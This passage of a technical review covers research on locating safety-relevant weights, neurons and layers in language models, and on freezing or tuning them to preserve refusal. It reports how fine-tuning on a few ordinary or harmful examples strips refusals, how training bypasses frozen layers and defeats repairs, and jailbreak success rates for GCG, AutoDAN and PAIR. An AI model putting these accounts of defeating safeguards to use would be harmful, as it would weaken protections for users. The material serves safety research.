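With fewer requests than neurons, the sum can't cover every direction, so training leaves a component of the random starting weights unchanged. Two classifiers with the same starting weights would share that component even if their training data differed. If Behrouzi and colleagues used one seed for both datasets, some of the agreement between datasets may come from the seed. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each dataset would show how much.

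Other researchers define the region as the overlap between searches. *SafeNexus* (2026) searches models that accept images as well as text, once for each kind of input, and keeps only the neurons that every search finds. Masking these neurons weakened safety without much loss of general ability. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for languages, which Li and colleagues left to future work. Zhang and colleagues also found that models tend to be safer in languages that have more safety neurons of their own. This makes differences between regions meaningful, because a region's size predicts behaviour. But intersecting the sets doesn't test whether they agree, because even very different sets can share some neurons, and those neurons may matter.

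### Limits and possible explanations

Li and colleagues name several limits of their study. They used public, mostly English datasets, a few models of moderate size, and only four methods. IoU counts only the weights that two sets share, so it treats a weight that narrowly misses the cutoff the same as one that ranks last. They also compared parameters and not the model's internal activity, where a common mechanism might be easier to see. They present their results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, not as a refutation of the benefits other researchers have reported in particular settings.

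One of their three possible explanations for the low overlap is that refusal uses different parameters for different requests. The correlations for Wanda, and more weakly for SNIP, fit this idea. It does less to explain why the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, which mix the same kinds of harm, still gave SafeNeuron regions with an IoU of only about 0.25.

Alternatively, there may be a safety region without a precise boundary. Each search would then find the core and a different selection of weights from the edge. The rise in IoU with larger $q$ is compatible with this. One could test it by counting the weights that appear in eight or nine of the ten regions, since there should be many if this explanation is right.

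Their suggestion that other neurons take over when a region is frozen might explain why protecting the region fails, but it doesn't explain the low overlap, because the searches are run on an unaltered model.

Sampling error is a simpler possible explanation. SNIP and Wanda estimate billions of scores from 128 examples, and Li and colleagues kept every dataset at its original size. Repeating the search with several thousand examples per dataset would help separate the explanations for these two methods, because disagreement due to sampling should shrink as the datasets grow, while disagreement due to differences between drug requests and fraud requests should remain.

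## What overlap between regions does and does not prove

An intersection over union (IoU) of 0.29 sounds low, but we can't judge it without knowing what chance would give. Suppose two searches each select a random share $q$ of a model's weights. On average they have $q^2$ of the weights in common and cover $2q-q^2$ between them, so the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

Two random selections of 1 percent of the weights have an expected intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.005. Ten such selections would almost never have a single one of Llama-2-7B's 6.48 billion layer weights in common. With real data and the same cutoff, Li and colleagues measured a ten-way IoU of 0.29 for SNIP and 0.57 for Wanda on this model. Both methods' selections must therefore depend on something that is the same across the ten datasets, although it may have nothing to do with refusal.

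### How much of each region is stable

The IoU of ten regions doesn't directly give the share of each region that all ten have in common. Working out that share involves assuming that the regions are equally large. This is true for SNIP and Wanda before utility weights are subtracted, because both take the same share of every row.

Let each region have size 1, let $c$ be the part common to all ten, and let $J$ be the IoU. Outside the common part, the regions add up to $10(1-c)$, counting a weight once for every region that contains it. If each of these other weights belongs to $m$ regions, there are $10(1-c)/m$ different ones, so

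$$J=\frac{c}{c+10(1-c)/m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c=\frac{10J}{m+(10-m)J}$$

The value of $m$ can be anything from 1, where every such weight appears in a single region, to 9, where it is missing from only one. These extremes give the bounds

$$\frac{10J}{9+J}\;\le\; c\;\le\;\frac{10J}{1+9J}$$

With an IoU of 0.29, the common part could therefore be anywhere from 31 to 80 percent of each region. With an IoU of 0.57, it could be 60 to 93 percent. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't prove that Wanda's common part is larger than SNIP's.

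Comparing the regions in pairs would narrow the ranges. If a weight in one region belongs to $m$ of the ten regions in total, the probability that it is also in another region chosen at random is $(m-1)/9$. Two regions therefore share $c+(1-c)(m-1)/9$ of their weights on average.

| Regions containing each weight outside the common part | SNIP, common to all ten | SNIP, IoU of a pair | Wanda, common to all ten | Wanda, IoU of a pair |
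|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.67 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 51% | 0.50 | 77% | 0.73 |
| 9 | 31% | 0.86 | 60% | 0.91 |

The middle row also gives the lowest possible average pairwise IoU, which even for SNIP's regions is 0.50, about a hundred times the chance level. If the true average were close to 0.50, about half of each SNIP region would be common to all ten. Li and colleagues computed the pairwise values but present them as heat maps without averages.

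The bounds don't apply to SafeNeuron or utility-isolated regions, because the sizes of these regions can differ between datasets. Suppose nine SafeNeuron regions have 1,000 neurons each and the tenth has 300, because a few unusual requests removed the rest. Even if all 300 appear in every other region, the IoU can't exceed 0.3. Reporting the size of each region would show how often this happens.

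### The missing control

Regions can easily overlap more than chance predicts without being specific to refusal. A score based only on the size of each weight would ignore the dataset, so ten searches would return identical regions, with an IoU of 1, whatever text they used. Weight size probably explains some of the overlap between Wanda's regions, and general language processing could add to it.

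Running the search on ten harmless datasets of the same size and format would settle this. If Wanda also had an IoU of about 0.57 across those datasets, the agreement between harmful datasets would be evidence about Wanda and the model, but not about refusal. Li and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they used only one harmless dataset.

The harmless datasets would have to be chosen carefully, because refusals resemble one another and answers to ten random sets of instructions may vary more. If the harmless regions overlapped less, that variety could be the reason. Ten sets of harmless refusals, or of answers in one fixed style, would make a fairer comparison.

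Eswar and colleagues come closest to running this control. They ranked whole rows of matrices in Llama-3.1-8B with a version of Wanda, once on text from Wikipedia and once on text from C4, a collection of web pages. The lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows had an IoU of 0.99 between the two, where chance would give 0.18. This shows that a Wanda ranking can be almost the same for two harmless collections. A row's score adds up thousands of weights, so it should vary less than the score of a single weight, and the result doesn't carry over directly to the top 1 percent of weights.

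### A ranking can be repeatable and wrong

That comparison is part of a larger audit, published in July 2026 by Eswar and colleagues, that tests whether rankings of rows are correct as well as repeatable. They rank all the rows in a model's attention and MLP matrices together, set a share of them to zero without retraining, and measure the damage. If a ranking is good, removing its lowest rows should do little harm and removing its highest should do a lot.

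They compare seven ways of ranking rows. Four are simple: random order, the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output, and Wanda summed over the row,

$$s_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot\text{RMS}(X_j)$$

where $\text{RMS}(X_j)$ is the typical strength of input $j$. The other three trace the model's prediction back to the rows that contributed to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's value backwards through the model and divides it at each step among the contributing units. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a zero baseline to the actual values. A consensus method averages each row's positions in the LRP and IG rankings.

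Perplexity on Wikipedia text measures the damage. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The *validity gap* is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the same number of lowest-ranked rows.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The second column is the Spearman correlation between rankings computed from 8 and from 128 text samples. It is 1 when the rows are in the same order in both rankings.

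| Ranking | Repeatability | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 30% removed | Validity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,000 | 645,000 | −117,000 |
| Weight size | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,000 |
| Mean output size | 0.994 | 140,000 | 931,000 | 791,000 |
| Wanda, summed over rows | 0.9998 | 360,000 | 976,000 | 616,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |
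| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million |

Wanda's ranking is almost perfectly repeatable, but removing the rows it ranks lowest raised Llama 3's perplexity to 360,000, which is worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Removing only the lowest 5 percent still raised perplexity to 78,000, compared with 38,000 for the highest 5 percent and 5,600 for a random 5 percent. LRP has the least repeatable ranking of the five that use data, but removing its lowest rows does far less damage.

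This is an easy test of repeatability because the 8 samples are part of the 128. But Wanda's rankings from Wikipedia and C4, which are separate collections, also had a correlation of 0.9998. More data didn't help Wanda. As the number of samples grew from 8 to 128, the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30 percent rose from 197,000 to 360,000 for Wanda and fell from 123 to 98 for IG.

The validity gap is a poor summary. Both Wanda removals destroyed this model, yet its gap of 616,000 looks like success. LRP's gap is about six times IG's, although removing IG's lowest rows does much less harm. Eswar and colleagues expect generic damage to cancel in the subtraction, but it may not, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss and two broken models can have enormously different perplexities. Subtracting the logarithms of the perplexities would be better, and gives differences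 of 1.0 for Wanda, 9.2 for LRP and 9.6 for IG.

Wanda's raw gap is negative on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, so the rows it ranks lowest matter more in those models than the rows it ranks highest. Gemma-3-12B is a partial exception, because removing the lowest-ranked 10 percent of rows left its perplexity unchanged at 19, but removing 15 percent raised it to 15,000.

This version of Wanda differs from the one Wei and colleagues used to find safety weights. It scores whole rows instead of single weights, and it computes the scores on general text instead of refusals. It also compares rows across the entire model, where typical weights and inputs differ in size between matrices, so it may take far too many rows from some matrices. Wei and colleagues compare weights only within a row and take the same share from each row, which prevents this.

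One of the audit's controls suggests that the share taken from each layer matters a great deal. Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but took as many from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity rose to only 459, better than the 830 for LRP's own rows, so LRP's advantage over random removal in this test came from how it spread the removals over the layers. The same control with IG's per-layer counts gave 1,301, against 98 for IG's own rows, so IG's choice of individual rows also mattered.

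The audit therefore shows, with a real method, that repeatability can't establish that a region is right. It doesn't show that the Wanda safety regions are wrong, but however high their IoU, they still need a test like the removal experiments of Wei and colleagues.

### Different rows can install the same refusals

In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues look for rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests, and remove them to make the model refuse more. The earlier ablation tests worked in the opposite direction.

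They measure how strongly the model favours the opening words of a refusal over the opening words of a helpful answer, such as "Sure". LRP or IG then estimates how far each row pushes this preference towards complying. They do this for 64 harmful requests and 64 matched harmless ones, and convert the results to ranks from 0 to 1 within each layer. The final score is

$$S_i=\big(r_i^{\text{harmful}}-r_i^{\text{harmless}}\big)-\lambda\,r_i^{\text{text}}$$

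where $r_i^{\text{text}}$ is the row's rank for predicting ordinary text and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for removing rows that language needs. With $\lambda=0.5$, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.20 scores 0.45, which makes it a good candidate for removal. One with ranks of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 scores −0.43, because it promotes compliance with every request and the model needs it for ordinary text.

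The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LRP. Each layer has as many random rows as LRP rows, and the figures for random rows are averages over three draws. Before any removal, the model refused 30 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful and solved 51 percent of school mathematics problems.

| Subject of the requests | Rows removed | Harmful requests refused, LRP rows removed | Harmful requests refused, random rows removed | Harmful-sounding requests refused, LRP rows removed | Mathematics solved, LRP rows removed |
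|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 78% | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 88% | 19% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 68% | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 62% | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 68% | 0% |

The intact model refused 49 percent of the requests about hate and 2 percent of the legal ones. Removing the LRP rows greatly raised refusals of hate and crime requests, while perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. The edited models also refused more than three quarters of the hate and crime requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate collection. The medical and legal results are weaker evidence, because removing 10 percent of the rows left the model unable to solve any of the mathematics problems.

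The edited models that improved on hate and crime also refused more than three quarters of the harmful-sounding requests, but less than 1 percent of the matched harmless ones. They seem to have become more likely to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request, rather than better at recognising harm. Across LRP, IG and the consensus method, the edits for hate and crime also lowered mathematics scores by 22 to 34 percentage points.

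The refusal rates are somewhat inflated. For each subject and method, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of rows, and reported the one with the most refusals that stayed within limits on perplexity and over-refusal. Neighbouring settings gave results within about 10 to 20 percentage points.

The random rows are also a weaker control than they seem, because they can include rows the model needs for language. In a separate test, removing a random 2 percent of rows raised perplexity to 32, and the model solved no mathematics problems. A fairer control would draw random rows from those that matter little for ordinary text. Selecting rows by mean activation partly provides this control. Removing those rows kept perplexity at 13 but lowered refusals of hate requests from 49 to 12 percent, so removing rows without hurting fluency isn't enough to produce refusal.

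LRP and IG succeed with mostly different rows, which is the most important result for interpreting overlap. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LRP raised refusals to 82 percent for hate and 91 percent for crime, and IG raised them to 84 percent for both. But across four models and all five subjects, the top 1 percent of rows from the two methods had an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.06, so 6 to 11 percent of each set was also in the other. The IoU of the LRP rows with a random set was about 0.005, the value expected by chance.

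For hate requests, the two methods also tended to select rows at different depths of this model. LRP found 44 percent of its top rows in the last third of the layers, while IG found 40 percent in the first third.

Eswar and colleagues call this redundancy, but it can occur without backup copies of a refusal mechanism. Suppose 100 rows each push the model slightly towards complying, and removing any 20 of them is enough to make it refuse. Two randomly chosen sets of 20 would share 4 rows on average, for an IoU of 0.11. Removing either set would make the model refuse, even though no row takes over from another. The audit can't distinguish these additive effects from true backup, and it doesn't claim that any particular set is necessary.

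If removing any one of many different sets of weights is enough to end refusal, low overlap between regions doesn't show that a search method failed. SNIP could return one set from fraud requests and another from drug requests, and removing either might work. The audit indirectly supports such differences between subjects. With LRP on Qwen3-8B, the top rows for hate and crime requests had an IoU of 0.45, and the top rows for medical and legal requests had an IoU of 0.29, but no pair across these two groups exceeded 0.13.

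However, the audit removes rows that favour compliance, while a safety region should contain the parameters that produce refusals. There may be many ways to make a model refuse but few ways to stop it refusing. Eswar and colleagues say their method could be reversed to remove refusal, but they withhold the code and the selections for doing so. So redundancy in safety regions is plausible, but this audit doesn't demonstrate it.

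### Entangled or redundant

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer a different reason why searches might disagree. They suggest that no part of the model serves only safety, because the same directions in weight space also serve general learning.

They studied subspaces, which are collections of directions, instead of individual weights or rows. To find candidates, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and applied a singular value decomposition to the difference. This gives directions $U_k$ that account for most of what alignment changed, and a matrix that keeps only the part of an update $\Delta$ lying along them:

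$$P_k=U_kU_k^{\top},\qquad \Delta_{\text{kept}}=P_k\Delta$$

Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Restricting the updates to the subspace preserved both the useful and the harmful changes better than restricting them to random subspaces of the same size. If the subspace were specific to safety, the restriction should have kept the harmful changes and lost the useful ones. They conclude that these directions are simply ones where any change has a large effect.

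In Llama-2-7B, though, the advantage of the top alignment directions over random ones was larger for harmful changes than for useful ones. Harmful fine-tuning raised a harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the top half of the alignment directions preserved 52 percent of that rise, while random halves preserved 21 to 25 percent. For the gain in mathematics, the top half preserved 60 percent and random halves preserved 50 percent. In Llama-3.2-1B, the advantage was about the same for both kinds of change. The evidence supports considerable entanglement, but not the stronger claim that the directions have nothing particular to do with safety.

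A second experiment fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, and removing the alignment directions was no more selective than removing random ones.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the overlap between subspaces directly. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two subspaces of dimensions $k_V$ and $k_W$, their overlap is

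$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

The overlap measure is 0 when two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. It was compared with the chance level, $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$, where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the dimensions of the two subspaces and $d$ is the number of dimensions available. For example, two random subspaces of 400 dimensions out of 4,000 would overlap by 0.1.

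Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If there were a safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both change safety. Some of the similarity between the useful and harmful updates could come from starting both fine-tuning runs at the same aligned model. That can't be the whole explanation, because in models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety training updates overlapped most, even though they had different starting points.

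The same measure gave a similar result for the models' internal activity. Mathematics prompts sometimes overlapped more with a set of harmful prompts than two harmful sets did with each other. Overlapping subspaces don't prove Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable, because two groups of points can fill the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line. The classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained on single attention heads could tell harmful from harmless instructions, which would be impossible if the two groups were inseparable.

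The results also don't exclude a safety region made of rows. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the largest directions of particular updates, and a small set of rows or a single narrow direction could matter for refusal without ranking among them. If no subspace separated safety from ability, no set of rows could either, because zeroing rows is itself a projection, in which $P$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the rows that stay and zeros for the rest.

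Entanglement and redundancy can both be true, since many interchangeable sets of rows might control refusal while also serving other abilities. The two explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about the weights left after subtracting the utility region. If safety is thoroughly entangled, little that matters for safety should be left, so removing those weights should have little effect on refusal. If safety is redundant but partly separable, the remaining weights could differ between datasets, yet each set could still be enough to control refusal.

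The evidence for entanglement is mixed. Most of the neurons that SafeNeuron reliably finds also rank high on harmless instructions, as expected under entanglement. But when Wei and colleagues removed a utility-isolated region from Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal collapsed but the model kept much of its accuracy, which is inconsistent with complete entanglement. The mathematics losses in the row-removal audit don't settle the question, because selections that failed to install refusal caused similar or larger losses.

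Li and colleagues cite the subspace study as the closest work to their own and conclude that safety seems to emerge from entangled, high-impact parts of the model. Their overlap figures don't establish this, because redundancy would also produce low overlap. Removing each of their ten utility-isolated regions in turn would be more informative. If every removal ended refusal with little damage to other abilities, the regions would be different but valid. If only a few did, the search would be unreliable. Li and colleagues leave the relation between overlap and actual safety to future work.

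## Freezing or tuning a region to protect refusal

Fine-tuning on very few harmless examples can undo refusal. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10 ordinary instructions with answers, the attack success rate (ASR) on direct harmful requests rose to 53 percent, and to 94 percent with 100 examples. To protect refusal while a customer fine-tunes a model, a developer could freeze the safety region or strengthen it beforehand with extra safety training. Researchers have tried both, and their results on freezing conflict.

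### Freezing weights, layers and neurons

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and repeated the fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR on 100 direct requests, in percent.

| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.2% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
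| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the model more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 10 examples. After training on 100 examples, freezing changed the outcome of only five requests, which could be due to chance.

The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea of a small protective region. The shares in the table match the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the layer weights when the total includes the embeddings, so Wei and colleagues evidently didn't subtract the utility weights here. If they used the same scores as before, the top 10 percent includes the whole region of under 3 percent whose removal had ended refusal. Freezing all of it made no difference, even with 10 examples.

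*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports the opposite for whole layers. Its fine-tuning method, SPPFT, freezes the safety layers by setting their gradients to zero and trains everything else. It preserved refusal far better than ordinary full fine-tuning, with five to nine layers frozen, depending on the model.

Li and Kim (2024) also found a benefit in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and that a few components are enough for this. They sort a model's units by whether they matter for safety, general ability, both or neither. Then they freeze some of those that matter for safety and fine-tune the model on all of Alpaca or all of Dolly, two public instruction collections with tens of thousands of examples between them. In NC State's press release about the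 work, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Li says that freezing these units lets a model keep its original safety while it adapts to a new field.

One version of the experiment froze about 7.5 percent of the units. Another froze every unit that matters for safety, including those that also matter for ability. In Llama 2 that was about 72 percent of the units, which is hard to describe as a few components. The Llama 3 runs also froze the first 12 layers, which include six of the seven layers that the safety-layer method identified in the 8-billion-parameter model, so we can't credit their result to the selected units alone. However, the frozen models trained for twice as many passes over the data, which gave them more opportunity to lose their refusals and probably makes the benefit of freezing look smaller than it was.

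### Freezing when the training data is harmful

A customer's data may also contain harmful requests with compliant answers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested freezing against such data, including on the four models and layer ranges from the safety-layer paper. They fine-tuned each model three times on 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze a block of the same number of layers higher up. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, as a range over the three runs.

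| Model | Safety layers | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Higher block frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

Freezing the safety layers preserved almost no refusals and wasn't clearly better than freezing the other block on any of the four models. The benefit originally reported therefore doesn't extend to training directly on harmful answers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* tested ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, so the two results don't contradict each other.

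Lee and colleagues also located a region of their own. They ran the original model and a damaged copy on the same text, and at one layer they replaced the copy's running vector with the original's at every token. Doing this at an early layer changed nothing, but doing it at any layer from a certain depth onwards restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that depth was about layer 15 to 17. They then froze every layer up to that depth, between half and five sixths of the layers, and repeated the fine-tuning on a fresh copy.

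| Model | Layers frozen | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | As many upper layers frozen | Lower layers frozen, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 | 0–1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 | 0–2 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 | 0–3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 | 0 |
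| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 | 0–1 |

The last four columns again show the percentage of harmful requests refused. With few harmful examples, freezing the lower layers preserved nearly all refusals in Llama and OLMo and some in Tulu and Qwen. With 100 examples, it preserved practically none, and a sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, did no better. In Llama, the protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25.

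Freezing could help a company whose customers fine-tune its model on data that accidentally includes a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, of which 5 were harmful. With the lower layers frozen, the model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0 to 10 percent with nothing frozen. It also kept nearly 90 percent of the improvement on the customer's task, measured by how well it predicted held-out answers. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to 8 to 14 percent, so a customer who wants to remove the refusals can add more harmful examples.

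A company could also filter the data before training. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li and colleagues used their safety-sensitive layer to flag training examples. Removing those examples reduced the loss of safety without freezing any parameters.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Fine-tuning data | What was frozen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10 to 100 ordinary instructions | 10 to 67% of weights | helps at 10 examples, hardly at 100 |
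| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | ordinary instructions, backdoor data | 5 to 9 layers | preserves most refusals |
| Li and Kim | all of Alpaca or Dolly | 7.5% of units, or up to about 72% | preserves safety |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 to 100 harmful examples | 5 to 9 layers, or 50 to 83% of layers | helps with few examples, fails at 100 |

The type of training data probably explains much of the disagreement about layers. Harmful examples reward compliance directly, so training will use any unfrozen parameter that makes compliance more likely. Ordinary instructions contain no harmful requests, so the loss doesn't improve when the model stops refusing such requests. Refusal then erodes only as a side effect, which freezing the right parameters may be enough to prevent.

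This can't explain why Wei and colleagues disagree with Li and Kim, since both fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca. The number of examples makes the disagreement harder to explain, because the freeze that worked was tested with far more data. The share frozen doesn't explain it either, at least for the larger version, because 67 and 72 percent are nearly the same.

A more likely explanation is the unit. Because Wei and colleagues take the same share of weights from every row, every output of every matrix stays partly trainable. Let $F_i$ be the set of free weights in row $i$. Training can still change output $i$ at token $t$ by

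$$\Delta y_{it}=\sum_{j\in F_i}\Delta W_{ij}\,x_{jt}$$

if the inputs stay the same. With 70 percent of the row frozen, a row of 4,096 weights has about 1,229 free ones. If the corresponding inputs at 1,229 tokens are linearly independent, these weights can produce any desired change at all of those tokens. Freezing 70 percent of the weights in this way restricts the model much less than it sounds. Freezing a whole row, by contrast, fixes how that output depends on its inputs, although the inputs themselves can still change.

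The training settings could matter as much as the choice of unit to freeze. Step size and the number of passes determine how far the weights move, and if the unfrozen model loses its refusals slowly, a freeze has little to prevent. Wei and colleagues chose a set-up in which 100 examples destroyed refusal almost completely. Testing both kinds of freeze in one set-up, with the same data and number of steps, would show whether the choice of unit matters.

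The result also depends on how refusal is measured. Wei and colleagues rely on phrase matching. Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if it is fluent and contains a refusal phrase, but they also used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify answers as safe or unsafe. After training on 100 harmful examples with nothing frozen, OLMo-2-13B gave unsafe answers to 89 to 95 percent of harmful requests. Freezing the lower layers reduced this rate to 23 to 63 percent, although standard refusals had practically disappeared whether or not those layers were frozen. Freezing the same number of upper layers instead left the rate at 89 to 96 percent.

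When the lower layers were frozen, 30 percent of answers across the six models contained no refusal phrase but counted as safe, compared with 7 percent when nothing was frozen. Almost all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request and added that it was illegal. Phrase matching therefore underestimates what freezing preserves, and the 89 percent ASR that Wei and colleagues report for their largest freeze may include such answers. But the benefit was small in Llama-3.1-8B, where 89 to 92 percent of answers were still unsafe.

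### Were the frozen regions better than random ones?

Freezing any large part of a model leaves less of it to train, which could slow the loss of refusal whatever that part does. A fair test therefore needs a comparison run that freezes an equal number of weights elsewhere. The main freezing experiment of Wei and colleagues has no such control, so their improvement at 10 examples may come from how many weights they froze, two thirds of the total, rather than which ones. Li and Kim didn't freeze a random set of equal size either.

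Lee and colleagues did include a control, which gives the best evidence that location matters. With five harmful examples, Llama refused at least 91 percent of harmful requests when they froze the lower 18 layers and at most 24 percent when they froze the upper 18.

The control is less useful when the frozen part is very large, because the two blocks then overlap. In Yi, which has 48 layers, the lower block is layers 0 to 39 and the upper block is layers 8 to 47, so they share 32 layers. This may be why both freezes worked on Yi. Several random selections of layers would be a better comparison than a single block at the other end, which might have a special role. Lee and colleagues also tested only layers, so we can't tell from their results whether freezing a SNIP or SafeNeuron region would beat freezing a random set of weights or neurons.

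### How fine-tuning gets round frozen parts

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, freezing a region preserves its parameters but doesn't ensure that the rest of the model still uses its output. Training can still change the region's inputs by altering earlier layers, or change the effect of its output by altering later ones.

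The experiment on lower layers isolates the second route. Freezing layers 0 to 17 keeps the vector that leaves layer 17 the same as in the original model for the same text, so any sign of harm that the lower layers detect is still there. The model stops refusing only because the later layers have learned to handle that vector differently.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the side-by-side comparison to see where the damage had moved. The table shows the first measured layer at which replacing the vector restored at least half of the recoverable refusals in Llama.

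| Layers frozen | Refusal returns at layer |
|---|---|
| none | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Some of this shift is unavoidable because refusal can return only above the boundary. Both models have the same vectors in the frozen part, so replacing one there has no effect. Refusal could have returned at layer 18, but it didn't return until about ten layers above the boundary. In the five other models, it returned two to nine layers above the boundary.

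In the run with nothing frozen, the later layers changed too, yet the original vector at layer 15 was enough to restore most refusals. The changes in the later layers could therefore disable refusal by themselves only after training with the lower layers frozen. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, the average change in each matrix that was still trainable grew to 1.57 times its size in the unrestricted run. So the trainable layers were doing something new, as the bypass hypothesis predicts. Training builds this new route, whereas the redundancy discussed earlier involves a spare route already in place.

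The hypothesis also fits the finding that freezing helps when there are few training examples. With the highest-scoring weights frozen, training has to change the remaining weights more to get the same result, and a few examples may not provide enough steps to do that. In that case, freezing only delays the loss of refusal.

The first route, through earlier layers, also seems to work. When Lee and colleagues trained only the first four layers on 100 harmful examples, refusal fell to between 0 and 32 percent in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. This is a serious problem for freezing a block in the middle, since the layers before it stay trainable. Training only the last four layers removed most refusals in five models, but in three of these most answers were not harmful. In Qwen, at most 2 percent were unsafe.

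Freezing nearly all of a model's layers sometimes preserved refusal. With only one of its 40 layers trainable, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90 to 96 percent of harmful requests and gave no unsafe answers. Four other models lost nearly all their refusals under the same restriction. Freezing this much would also leave a customer little to train.

The evidence for bypassing is strong for these models, but it comes from one kind of harmful training data, and Lee and colleagues moved the boundary step by step only in Llama. They didn't examine the inside of a model that had lost its refusals through harmless fine-tuning, the case for which Wei and colleagues proposed the hypothesis.

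Repairing a model after fine-tuning presents a similar difficulty. Lee and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to each matrix's update and removed the two strongest directions. After short fine-tuning of the attention matrices, this restored refusal to 76–100 percent in four models. In Llama, longer training of all seven matrices per layer cut the restored refusals to about a third of the original level, and an attacker who spread the update over many directions defeated the repair completely.

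### Strengthening the region first

SN-Tune, by Zhao and colleagues, trains the safety neurons found by their search instead of freezing them. It makes a single pass over 50 harmful requests paired with refusals, with the gradients of all other neurons set to zero. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after tuning, for direct requests and three attacks: GCG, which optimises an adversarial suffix; AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts; and PAIR, which rewrites the request.

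| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GCG | 74 | 4 | 88 | 6 |
| AutoDAN | 82 | 0 | 91 | 4 |
| PAIR | 76 | 4 | 68 | 8 |
| Average | 65.5 | 2.0 | 70.8 | 4.5 |

The procedure also taught base models to refuse, lowering the average ASR of Llama-2-7B from 98.8 to 5.3 percent. These are large effects for training on 50 examples, and scores on general tests didn't fall. Llama 3's score in school mathematics rose from 63.2 to 69.6 percent. It is hard to see why training on refusals would improve mathematics, so differences of a few points on these tests probably mean little.

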